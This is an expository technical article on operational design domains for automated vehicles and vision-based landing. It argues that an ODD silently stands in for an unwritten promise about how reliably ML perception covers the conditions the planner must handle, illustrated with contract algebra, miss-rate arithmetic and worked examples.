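# Operational Design Domains as Implicit Coverage Contracts Between Perception and Planning

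## What an operational design domain is and who relies on it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day, in which engineers have designed an automated vehicle or aircraft function to operate. The ODD of a motorway driving system may be dry, divided motorways with four lanes. The ODD of a town shuttle may be a fixed route, driven at low speed and shared with pedestrians and cyclists. Designers do not claim that the function is safe outside its ODD, and they have to provide a way for it to stop or hand over to a human.

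Manufacturers, regulators and operators use the ODD to agree on where and when a system may run. The ODD also matters inside the vehicle, because the software that chooses a path depends on other software to recognise what is on the road in every condition the ODD allows. That recognition software is now mostly built with machine learning, so the evidence that it works comes from a finite set of examples, which may not include all of those conditions.

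### From sensors to control

A common design splits driving into four stages. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw data. Perception turns this data into a description of the surroundings that gives the lanes, the free space, and the type, position and speed of each object. The planner uses that description to choose the vehicle's path and speed. Control converts these into steering, braking and acceleration.

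Suppose a shuttle is travelling at 25 km/h along a shopping street, at dusk, in light rain. A woman in a dark coat steps out from between two parked vans onto a zebra crossing 20 metres ahead. The camera records a small dark patch against wet asphalt, and the lidar gets a few reflections from her shoulders. Perception combines the two into one entry: pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, walking left at 1.4 metres per second. The planner projects her path forward, finds that it crosses the shuttle's, and sets a speed profile that reaches zero before the crossing. Control applies the brakes. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 7 metres a second and needs roughly 10 metres to stop gently, so perception has about a second and a half to produce the entry.

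The planner does not receive the camera image, so if the entry is missing, the planner's input describes an empty crossing. Driving on is the correct plan for that input.

### How the standards define the domain

The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The April 2021 edition was still current as of March 2026. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

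ODDs matter most at Levels 3 and 4, where the system does the whole driving task but only under limited conditions. A Level 5 system would have an unlimited ODD, according to ISO 34503, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for writing ODDs (ISO, 2023). Each feature has exactly one ODD. ASAM, an association that writes data standards for the car industry, gives the example of a Level 4 highway feature that works by day and by night in fair weather. This feature has a single ODD that includes both day and night, although engineers sometimes credit it with several.

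An ODD describes the conditions a system can handle, which may differ from those in the real world, so ISO defines two more terms. The target operational domain is the real conditions where someone intends to deploy the system. The current operational domain, or "current conditions" for short, is the conditions around the vehicle at this moment. For example, if a shuttle's ODD excludes snow but the shuttle serves a town where it snows in January, the target domain extends beyond the ODD. On a dry June afternoon, the current conditions are still within the ODD.

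ISO is not quite consistent about whether the target domain or the ODD should be larger. It expects the target domain often to contain the ODD, but a few lines later it expects the ODD of any system operating in the target domain to contain that domain. The two statements are compatible if the first describes the usual situation and the second is a requirement for operating without interruption. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence of the target domain, and it asks for an objective boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle crosses it.

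Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, complains that J3016 leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, and restates the idea as set theory. List the attributes that matter, $A_1, \dots, A_n$, and for each one the set of values it can take, $D_1, \dots, D_n$. The operational domain, the world at large, is then every combination of values:

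$$OD = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$$

An ODD specification is a finite set of statements about the attributes, joined by "and". Shakeri's sample has three: the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. The ODD is the set of combinations of attribute values for which all the statements are true. Current conditions are one such combination to check, which means evaluating each statement for them. The sample's English sentence allows speeds up to and including 60 km/h, but its formula allows only speeds below 60 km/h, which shows how easily a boundary can change by mistake between the two.

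European aviation uses the same words differently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides an AI-based system into subsystems and identifies AI/ML constituents within them. An AI/ML constituent is a bounded group of hardware and software items that includes at least one machine-learning model and the conventional processing before and after it. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for an operational domain at the system level and an ODD at the constituent level, which is in effect a model-level ODD. ASAM uses "operational domain" to mean the real world, whereas EASA uses it to mean part of a system's specification. EASA also ties both the operational domain and the ODD to the data that a model uses in training and in operation, a link absent from the J3016 definition.

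The aviation rules are still being developed. EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Meanwhile, developers have had to work out the format themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a tabular language for defining both of EASA's domains because, it says, EASA gives no further guidance on how to define them. Stefani (2026) observes that an ODD is often just a list, although EASA expects applicants to show that they have verified the system across the whole ODD.

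### What an ODD contains

ISO 34503 sorts the attributes of an operational design domain into three groups. Scenery elements are the things that do not move: zones, junctions, bridges and similar structures, temporary structures such as road works, and the drivable area's type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions are weather (temperature, wind, rain and snow), particulates such as fog and smoke, illumination, and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the subject vehicle itself.

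Much of this goes back to PAS 1883, a taxonomy that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2020. The international standard, ISO 34503, has since superseded parts of it. The 2025 edition of PAS 1883, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide*, is a guide to applying the ISO standard. It drops the superseded material and explains the grammar of ODD statements with more examples. BSI states that it also adds attributes for the type of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. ISO 34503 itself remains in its first edition, published in August 2023.

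The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, wrote a best practice with a narrower aim, for fleets of Level 4 vehicles not owned by individuals (AVSC, 2020). It defines a shared list of variables, from which manufacturers choose the ones they need to describe an ODD to public agencies and the public.

An ODD for an urban shuttle, arranged in ISO's groups, might read as follows. The shuttle and the numbers are invented.

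| Group | Attribute | Permitted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | One fixed loop of 4 km in the town centre |
| Scenery | Roads | Two-way asphalt streets, one lane each way, speed limit 30 km/h |
| Scenery | Junctions | T-junctions, signalled crossroads, zebra crossings; no roundabouts |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | No road works in the shuttle's lane |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour |
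| Environment | Snow and ice | None falling, none on the road |
| Environment | Fog and smoke | Visibility of at least 150 m |
| Environment | Illumination | Daylight, dusk, and night with street lighting on |
| Environment | Connectivity | Working mobile link to the control centre |
| Dynamic | Traffic agents | Cars, vans, buses, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Dynamic | Subject vehicle | Up to 25 km/h |

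The shopping-street scene, with its dusk and light rain, falls within this ODD. The woman, her dark coat and the parked vans that hid her belong to a scenario rather than to the ODD itself. A scenario adds the behaviour of particular road users to a part of the ODD, and one ODD allows an enormous number of scenarios.

DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a paper from the French transport ministry, takes a different approach from the table. DGITM treats the vehicle's own speed as a capability of the system, and it keeps even the legal speed limit in its list only hesitantly, as a proxy for traffic conditions. It also leaves out the hazards that the system can recognise, such as the smallest object it can detect. DGITM argues that a driver could hardly learn a list of these hazards, and that the list would reveal detection capabilities that manufacturers guard as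 trade secrets. This is a reasonable choice for a document that has to match vehicles to routes, but it means that the public description of an ODD can omit what perception is able to detect.

Some attributes are in the list only because they affect perception. DGITM reproduces a 2020 Korean classification for an autonomous shuttle on an arterial road, with the reason each attribute matters. The classification includes weather and time of day because changes in light affect how well the system detects its surroundings. Similarly, Hawkins writes in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, that the ODD should describe the lighting if the cameras work poorly in bright light at oblique angles, such as low sun.

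The sample ODD has no entry for low sun. Shakeri discusses a permissive reading, under which an attribute the ODD omits may take any value, so the shuttle may drive straight into a setting sun. A restrictive reading would forbid whatever the table omits, so the shuttle could hardly ever drive. ASAM addresses this by asking for completeness only relative to a chosen list of attributes. The list can never be exhaustive, but an ODD should classify every value of each listed attribute as inside or outside the domain.

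To make such checks practical, ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0 free of charge on 3 April 2025. OpenODD is a data model for writing ODDs in machine-readable formats, including ordinary spreadsheets, and for translating between them. As of 2026, ASAM has it in maintenance mode and makes only small changes. At a 2026 seminar, a Volkswagen engineering manager presented the company's use of OpenODD for Level 4 vehicles, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

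### Training data, test data and misses

Developers train a machine-learning model to detect pedestrians by collecting images and having people mark the pedestrians in them, rather than by writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. These labelled images are the training data. In supervised learning, as EASA describes it, an algorithm runs the model on the training data, measures the difference between the model's output and the labels, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that difference. Developers keep a separate set of labelled images, the test data, out of this process and use it to measure how well the model performs on images it was not trained on.

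The training distribution describes how often each kind of input turns up, given where, when and how the team gathered its data. A team that records on summer weekdays will have many bright streets and few wet ones at night. The ODD comes from a specification rather than the recording schedule, so someone has to make sure that the ODD and the training distribution agree.

Miss rate is the share of objects really present that perception fails to report. Suppose that the test data contain 2,000 pedestrians, 1,900 of them in daylight and 100 at night, and that the model misses 10 in each group. The overall miss rate is 20 in 2,000, or 1 per cent. In daylight it is about 0.5 per cent, and at night 10 per cent. If the shuttle met half of its pedestrians after dark, it would miss more than 5 per cent of them, with the same model and the same test results. A miss rate therefore means little without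 the mix of conditions behind it. (In practice the figure also depends on distance and on how long a miss lasts, since a pedestrian missed in one camera frame may appear in the next.)

### Who reads an ODD

Developers use an ODD to identify the ranges their sensors and algorithms have to handle and the criteria by which the vehicle should detect that it is leaving the ODD. ASAM's list of intended users includes people who prepare data, who want to estimate how completely a collection of recordings covers the ODD before they pay for labels. It also includes test engineers, who want to know whether a scenario they have written falls within the ODD.

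A safety assessor uses the operational design domain (ODD) to limit what has to be proved. According to Hawkins, the safety case for a vehicle must show that it operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the evidence for safe operation within the conditions is too weak, the remedy is to narrow them. Hawkins also warns that an important condition omitted from the ODD may be missed throughout the assurance process, because assessors use the ODD both to design tests and to judge dataset coverage.

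Regulators use the ODD to set the terms of an approval. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires that a system pose no unreasonable risk within its declared boundaries. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA describes assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely "within its declared operational domain". Public bodies can also write ODDs. ISO gives the example of a city council that includes one in the procurement specification for a mobility service, where it describes what the council wants rather than what any vehicle can do.

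Operators have to apply the ODD to actual streets. French law has a separate concept for this, the field of use, which is defined for specific routes or zones and must comply with the design domain of the technical system. NDS Association, which maintains a digital map standard, describes one way to apply the ODD. A server uses infrastructure data and fleet reports, with human supervision where needed, to mark each road or lane as allowed or prohibited. The vehicle evaluates these marks as it drives.

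The engineer who writes the planner reads the same document and learns that the shuttle must cope with pedestrians at dusk in up to 5 mm of rain an hour. Other branches of engineering use assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Such a contract would also specify how reliably perception reports those pedestrians, but ISO's attribute groups have no entry for a miss rate.

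## How the domain comes to stand in for a promise about inputs

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is the component's assumptions about its inputs and surroundings and $G$ is its guarantees. Datasheets for electronic parts have this form, as Incer, Badithela and colleagues note in *Pacti* (2023). The part performs as described as long as, for example, the temperature and input voltage stay within stated limits.

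In the formal theory, the assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible history of all the system's variables. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines an implementation of a contract as a component that delivers $G$ in every environment that meets $A$. The component doesn't have to deliver $G$ in any other environment, so a pedestrian detector that detects no one at night can still implement a contract that assumes daylight.

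The method exists so that separate teams can divide the work. A carmaker can split a vehicle's specification into two contracts, build one component itself and order the other from a supplier. If the two contracts together imply the vehicle's specification, both companies know before either component exists that the two will fit together.

### Composing perception with the planner

Suppose a car drives through a town at up to 50 km/h, and its perception and planner have the following contracts (the figures are invented).

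- Perception assumes ($A_P$) daylight or street lighting, and at most 5 mm of rain an hour. It guarantees ($G_P$) that anyone standing in the lane ahead is on its object list from 35 metres away onwards.
- The planner assumes ($A_L$) that anyone standing in the lane is on the list from 31 metres onwards. It guarantees ($G_L$) that the car stops before reaching them.

The contract for the two together, in the form that Incer and colleagues give, is

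$$A = (A_P \cap A_L) \cup \neg(G_P \cap G_L), \qquad G = G_P \cap G_L$$

Here $\neg$ means everything outside a set, and a guarantee counts as kept wherever its own assumption fails. The combined guarantee requires both guarantees to hold. The combined assumption includes an extra term besides the two assumptions because one component may supply part of what the other assumes, as *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains, and then the outside world does not have to supply that part.

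Engineers discharge an assumption by showing that another component's guarantee secures it. Here they must show that $A_P \cap G_P \subseteq A_L$, which holds because a person who is on the list from 35 metres onwards is on it at 31 metres. If a behaviour is in $A_P$ and perception keeps its guarantee, the behaviour is also in $A_L$, so it is in $A_P \cap A_L$. If perception breaks its guarantee, the behaviour is in $\neg(G_P \cap G_L)$. Either way it is in $A$, so the car as a whole needs only the light and rain conditions of $A_P$. If perception guaranteed only 25 metres, the proof would fail, even though each component might still satisfy its own contract.

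McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, treat this proof as a separate piece of work. They write for engineers who build assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has some property such as safety. Each component gets its own module in the case, and so does each connection from one component's guarantee to another's assumption. Evidence that perception and the planner each work is therefore not enough, because the case must also show that perception's guarantee satisfies the planner's assumption. If a supplier later changes the perception system, the planner's module can stay as it is, and only the connecting argument needs new scrutiny.

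### The planner's unwritten assumption

When engineers compose two contracts, the result should omit the variables that pass between the components. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) calls these variables irrelevant because they describe how the components connect and are of no use to someone who wants the contract for the whole system. A properly derived contract for the car would mention rain and light but not the object list. It would look a lot like an ODD, so it is easy to mistake an ODD for a contract derived this way.

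The same paper gives the condition for removing a variable correctly. In the terms used here, a statement $\Psi$ about outside conditions may replace the planner's assumption only if

$$\Gamma \wedge \Psi \models A_L$$

where $\Gamma$ is what perception guarantees and $\models$ means "implies". An engineer who reads "rain up to 5 mm an hour" in the ODD and designs the planner accordingly has put the ODD in the place of $\Psi$. But there is no $\Gamma$. Researchers have begun to write such guarantees down as perception contracts, but an ordinary ODD comes without one. The planner relies instead on an implicit coverage contract, the unwritten assumption that perception performs well enough for it everywhere in the ODD.

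Three sets of conditions make this assumption easier to examine. Let $O$ be the ODD, $C$ the conditions that the data cover, and $F$ the conditions in which perception is good enough for the planner. For a combination of conditions $c$, such as dusk with light rain, let $m(c)$ be the miss rate and $\tau(c)$ the highest miss rate the planner can tolerate. Then $F$ contains every $c$ for which $m(c) \le \tau(c)$, and the planner needs

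$$O \subseteq F, \quad \text{that is,} \quad m(c) \le \tau(c) \ \text{for every } c \text{ in } O$$

A typical test report gives an average over the data instead, where $w(c)$ is the share of the test data that comes from condition $c$:

$$\bar{m} = \sum_{c \in C} w(c)\, m(c)$$

Good test results can show that $O$ and $F$ overlap, but the planner needs one to contain the other. Waqas, Naik and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Function Contracts for Vehicular Mission Planning*, prove a similar result for controllers that take over from one another, for instance when the speed limit changes. If the two controllers' safe sets overlap at the moment of switching, at least one path through both is safe, but every path is safe only if the earlier set lies entirely inside the later one.

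### Four links between the evidence and the promise

To get from the average to the promise, engineers have to establish four things:

1. The current conditions lie in $O$.
2. $C$ covers $O$.
3. Performance on the data carries over to the same conditions in operation.
4. The quantity they measured is the one the planner needs.

Each can fail while the other three hold. If a shuttle's ODD requires 150 metres of visibility and the shuttle enters fog with 80 metres, tests from inside the ODD no longer apply. Detecting that the shuttle has left the ODD may depend on perception. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, writes the ODD explicitly into a chain of contracts in which one layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. In that design, a robot that leaves the ODD loses every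 guarantee further down the chain. However, the monitor that decides whether the robot has left uses an estimate of the world computed from sensor and perception data, so the check relies partly on perception, which is itself only supposed to work inside the ODD.

Coverage fails most easily for combinations of conditions. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car using high beam in fog, on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. This is within the car's operating domain, but a development dataset meant to represent normal driving is unlikely to contain it. Perception might still work in this case, and it might fail in conditions the team recorded thousands of times. So $O \subseteq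 C$ is neither necessary nor sufficient for $O \subseteq F$. Covering a condition provides evidence about how perception performs in it, and that evidence may be unfavorable.

Performance may not carry over if the recorded images differ from those the vehicle's sensors will capture in the same weather and light. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring that the sensor position in every sample be representative of the position on the vehicle, which would exclude aerial views of the road. They also allow a team to record data from a similar vehicle if the team states and justifies the compromise.

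Choosing a measure is a separate problem, because a test cannot measure a model's safety directly. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 and misreading it as 70 each count as one error, though the second is far more dangerous. AMLAS also gives an example requirement to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The planner would still have no information about how far away the missed people were or how long the misses lasted.

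In another AMLAS example, a detector cannot reach its required 80 per cent accuracy on each frame, so the system takes the majority result over a series of frames. Suppose the series has five frames and the detector is right on 80 per cent of frames. If its errors are independent, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. But errors can be correlated, for example when a pedestrian wears a dark coat that is hard to detect in all five frames. If the detector's errors always affect all five frames together, the majority is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

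### Three regions of failure

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts threatening inputs by where they lie. Its sets contain images and $O$, $C$ and $F$ contain conditions, but the two schemes largely correspond.

| Region | Example for the shuttle | What has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | Fog with 80 m visibility | Current conditions are not in $O$ |
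| Inside the ODD, out of distribution | A lit street at night, when all recordings are from daytime | $C$ does not cover $O$, or the images differ from the recorded ones |
| In distribution, but wrong | A pedestrian missed on a street much like hundreds in the training data | Possibly nothing, since an average allows some misses |

The last row shows that better coverage will not fix every error. Dario and colleagues use a model's "scope" to mean the set of inputs on which the model is correct. $F$ contains conditions in which the model is correct often enough, so it can include dusk with light rain even though the model misses the occasional pedestrian there. Some in-distribution errors come from attacks that alter an image in ways a human would not notice, but often nobody can explain why the model failed.

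None of the three regions captures a poor choice of measure. For example, a detector that draws the right box around a pedestrian but delivers it half a second late is correct on every image, even though the planner gets the box too late.

Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD because developers usually collect data to represent an ODD they have already specified. They say that this is a choice and that the two sets need not be related in theory. In the landing dataset they use for their monitoring experiment, only about 64 per cent of the training images fell within the ODD. They also don't treat every unusual input as a failure, since a model may perform well on some inputs unlike its training data.

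### Stopping in the rain

Rain affects both sides of the inequality $m(c) \le \tau(c)$. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before it brakes and $a$ its deceleration, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car travels about 7 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road takes another 16 metres, for a total of about 23. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², braking takes 24 metres and the total is about 31. The planner must therefore receive the detection of a pedestrian 8 metres earlier on the wet road.

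Rain also makes pedestrians harder to detect. Suppose perception detects them reliably at up to 40 metres in dry weather and 28 metres in rain (both figures are invented). The car then has 17 metres to spare in dry weather but is 3 metres short in rain. An ODD that permits rain up to 5 mm an hour includes both cases. A test report might also include both if the team counted detections at 25 metres, where perception is reliable in both conditions.

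The problem is easy to fix, because at about 47 km/h the car can stop within 28 metres on the wet road. But someone has to know the 28-metre figure to work out that speed, and the ODD's entry for rain does not contain it.

Hawkins and colleagues come closer with a sample requirement that perception identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the vehicle is 50 metres away. This would leave 19 metres to spare in the wet example. It would be inadequate above about 65 km/h, so whether the requirement is sufficient depends on speed as well as distance.

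### What an average hides

Suppose perception has a miss rate of 1 per cent in 99 per cent of driving, and 40 per cent in the remaining 1 per cent, when the sun is low and the road is wet. The average is

$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 1.39\%$$

The earlier day-and-night example went wrong because the test data had a different mix of conditions from the shuttle's actual work. Here the average can mislead the planner even when the mix is exactly right, because conditions tend to persist. A shuttle that sets off westwards at five o'clock on a wet October afternoon may have the sun in its cameras for the whole trip. Every pedestrian it meets then falls in the bad 1 per cent, and it misses 40 per cent of them.

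An operator can use the average miss rate to estimate how many pedestrians a fleet will miss in a year, but the average puts very little limit on the miss rate in any one condition. Because every term in the sum is nonnegative, the miss rate in condition $c$ can be at most $\bar{m}/w(c)$. If a team requires an average of no more than 1 per cent, the miss rate can reach 10 per cent in a condition that makes up 10 per cent of the data, and 100 per cent in a condition that makes up 1 per cent.

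### Why the contract stays unwritten

AMLAS gives an example in which developers assume an object classifier will be used only in good lighting. The assumption may come from the sensors' capabilities, earlier uses, or the training and test data. If someone later uses the system in low light, the classifier may not meet its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to record the assumption and check it in operation. In a related example, a car with a daylight-only pedestrian detector hands control back to the driver when the light drops below a set level.

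That check would catch dusk but would miss another problem in the same guidance, where testers find that a model fails more often on images with bright sunlight. Those images have plenty of light, so they would pass. These examples are illustrations rather than reports of real vehicles, but they show that an assumption can be written down and still be the wrong one.

Machine learning also gives developers less reason to write their assumptions down. AMLAS observes that people often regard the requirements as implicit in the data, and that part of the appeal is being able to leave them vague. If developers collect only daylight images of pedestrians, they restrict the detector to daylight, even if no one writes that limit in a specification.

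Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, looked for the consequences in ordinary software projects. Between November 2019 and July 2020, they interviewed 20 practitioners who had built or deployed systems with machine learning in them. They collected 140 examples of mismatch, in which a wrong assumption about part of the system had caused a problem that better communication would have avoided. Because one mismatch could involve several missing facts, they counted 232 instances of information that nobody had passed on:

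| Subject of the missing information | Share of instances |
|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% |
| Operational environment (the computers that run the model) | 16% |
| Task and purpose | 15% |
| Raw data | 10% |
| Development environment | 9% |
| Operational data | 8% |
| Training data | 6% |

Only some of these instances concern the planner's problem. Within the trained-model category, 14 per cent concerned decisions, assumptions, limitations and constraints, or about 12 of the 232 instances overall. Another 11 per cent concerned evaluation results such as false negative rates. Test cases and interface specifications were more common, at 17 per cent each. Software engineers also said that the test data they received often left out input errors and out-of-distribution cases.

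In a follow-up survey, 30 of 31 respondents rated information about a model's assumptions and constraints as important or very important to share, yet this information still went missing. The study cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers counted only problems that sharing information would have solved. The interviewees were mostly data scientists recruited from the researchers' own contacts, and the study was not specific to vehicles.

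*Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people about how companies in the car industry define the conditions for machine-learning perception. Seven worked for two suppliers, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. A focus group of four interviewees then voted on which of the resulting themes were real problems.

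The group agreed that companies often fail to document assumptions about operating conditions as assumptions, so developers cannot tell them apart from facts. It also agreed that the developers who write driving functions have too little say in defining those conditions, and often have no direct contact with the person who wrote the requirements. Even "good weather" had no clear meaning. This is a small study centred on one supplier, and some of its complaints are out of date. All 13 interviewees wanted a standard format for ODDs, and ISO 34503 and OpenODD have since appeared. A standard format makes an ODD easier to exchange, but it cannot show which entries have been tested.

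The interviews also showed that two companies can produce similar-looking ODDs by opposite routes. One interviewee described starting with a use case, working out where it would take place, and deriving the ODD from that. Another described starting with a small ODD and widening it as the team learned what the system could do. An ODD derived from a use case is mostly a requirement that perception has yet to meet, while one widened through experience partly describes what perception already does. A planner engineer who receives only the finished document cannot tell which kind it is.

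### The ODD as shorthand

The ODD is a sensible shorthand for all this. Carmakers, suppliers and regulators all use it, and every interviewee in the study by Heyn and colleagues already associated it with guarantees of safety and performance. It also stays stable when a team retrains its perception model, which may happen every few weeks and changes $F$ each time. Few planner teams would want a new table of miss rates for thousands of combinations of conditions after each retraining.

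Another advantage of speed and rainfall is that a vehicle can measure them as it drives. It cannot measure its own miss rate, because it has no list of the pedestrians it failed to detect. A full written contract may also be unattainable, since, as Dario and colleagues point out, developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operating domain completely.

The shorthand is most defensible when the ODD is narrow and the team has widened it only after testing each extension. Heyn's interviewees complained that this approach makes systems overly cautious and slow to develop, but it keeps $O$ close to the part of $F$ supported by evidence.

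This stability is also a drawback, because if retraining makes perception worse in wet dusk, $F$ shrinks but the ODD stays the same. A yes-or-no boundary also treats 4.9 mm of rain like a dry road, although the stopping example shows that the planner should treat them differently. Most of the interviewees wanted an additional description of conditions beyond the ODD in which performance is degraded but still safe. Shakeri adds that a vehicle's sensors may be able to measure only some attributes of its surroundings, so the ODD's advantage of being measurable is only partial.

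The ODD is a reasonable way to tell people where a vehicle may drive, but a poor way to specify what inputs a planner will get. When it is used for both, a failure can leave nobody clearly at fault. Perception may have met its target of a low average miss rate, and the planner may have planned correctly for the list of objects it received, but neither team's specification included a promise about the planner's inputs.

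## Where coverage is lost between the written domain and the training set

Before they can train a model, engineers have to turn the ODD into labelled images, usually in five steps. They write the ODD for the whole system, restate it for the machine-learning component, specify a dataset, collect the data, and label each item with the conditions it shows. Each step starts from the output of the one before, so if a condition is left out early, nothing in the later steps prompts anyone to put it back.

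Vision-based landing is a convenient example because its ODD is short and mostly numerical. A camera on the aircraft photographs the ground ahead during the approach, and a model draws a box around the runway. Other software then works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image.

### Writing the runway ODD

Dario and colleagues define the ODD for the detection task in four clauses:

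1. The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline and the "piano keys", a row of white stripes at its threshold.
2. The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
3. The whole runway is visible in the image, with nothing hiding any part of it.
4. The landing takes place in clear daylight, without fog, rain or other adverse weather.

The approach cone sets limits on six quantities, three for the aircraft's position relative to the runway and three for its attitude.

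| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

At 3 nautical miles, the aircraft may be roughly 210 to 370 metres above the runway and up to about 390 metres to either side of its centreline.

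Clause 2 excludes even some aircraft that are perfectly lined up with a runway. If an airport has two parallel runways 300 metres apart, an aircraft lined up with one is also inside the other's cone until it is about 2.3 nautical miles away. It therefore starts its approach outside the ODD and enters it later without changing course.

The ODD also depends on the available data. Dario and colleagues wrote theirs to fit the landing function and the limits of the tool that generated their images. They used LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset whose 12,212 training images are synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio. Their ODD leaves out night and rain, which a landing system would eventually have to handle.

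### Objects and events that no clause mentions

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) notes that the written domain rests on human understanding of variation. The domain can therefore contain only the conditions its writers thought of.

Some omissions from the written ODD are deliberate. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list four areas that a developer of automated vehicles has to validate: the ODD, object and event detection and response, vehicle manoeuvres, and fault management. Much of what perception has to recognise therefore falls under objects and events rather than the ODD.

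Koopman and Fratrik list objects such as children and injured people who may not follow the rules of the road, funeral processions, street dining, farm animals, spilled cargo, and low-flying aircraft. They also list events such as a civilian directing traffic, a police officer ordering the vehicle to pull over, someone crossing far from a junction, an attempted carjacking, and a flock of animals on the road. They concede that any such list is probably incomplete.

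The invented shuttle ODD permits pedestrians, so it permits a pedestrian who is waving traffic through a red light. A dataset built from that ODD could contain 10,000 pedestrians without including one who does this. Behaviour is especially easy to miss. A wave, for example, lasts a second or two, and a single image of it may look like someone hailing a taxi.

The runway ODD has a similar omission. A truck parked just beside the runway breaks none of the ODD's clauses, although one on the runway arguably breaks clause 3 because it hides a little of the runway. Adding every such object to the ODD would be impractical. A team can safely leave them out if it keeps a second list of objects and events and uses both the ODD and the list to specify its data.

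### From conditions in the world to properties of an image

The runway detector receives pixels, so the second step restates the ODD in terms of images, producing the model-level ODD. According to Dario and colleagues, Cappi, Cohen and others did this for vision-based landing in a 2024 paper. They projected the aircraft's position and attitude into the image geometrically and listed the visual features that people use to find a runway.

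The simplest part of the projection is size. If a camera has focal length $f$, measured in pixels, then an object of width $W$ at distance $d$ has a width in the image of about

$$w = \frac{fW}{d}$$

Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a runway is 45 metres wide (both figures are invented). The runway's threshold is about 300 pixels wide at the near limit of the cone and 8 at the far limit. If software shrinks the image to a third of its width before the model receives it, those 8 pixels become fewer than 3. The system ODD permits 3 nautical miles with or without the shrinking, although a model that receives the smaller image has far fewer pixels to use. If the training images came from a camera with twice the focal length, the dataset would contain no runways as small as 8 pixels wide, even if it covered every permitted distance.

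Light and weather are harder to restate because no formula connects them to pixel values. "Clear daylight" includes a sun behind the aircraft and a sun shining into the lens. In an ODD for road vehicles, "two-way asphalt street" includes new asphalt, which is nearly black, and old asphalt, which is pale grey. The same rainfall gives a different image depending on whether a drop is sitting on the lens. One way to write this is

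$$x = h(c, u)$$

where $x$ is the image, $c$ is the combination of conditions the ODD describes, and $u$ is everything else that affects the picture, such as exposure, focus, paint and dirt. Recording data for a condition $c$ covers it only for the values of $u$ that happened to occur on the day.

An experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how much $u$ can matter. They degraded 2,212 synthetic test images with blur, noise, fog and excess brightness. The detector made an error on about 20 per cent of the original images and on 62 per cent of those with the strongest defocus blur. A check of the approach cone gives the same results for both sets because the recorded positions and attitudes were unchanged.

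*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) works through the full restatement of a system ODD as a model-level ODD, for a ground camera that detects intruding drones. The system ODD allows two types of drone between 0.5 and 1 metre in size; urban, suburban and rural surroundings; times from 6 am to 10 pm; and light from sunny to slightly cloudy. The model-level ODD instead limits the drone's size in pixels, the image's mean brightness, and how fine the background texture may be. It also requires drones to be spread evenly over the image.

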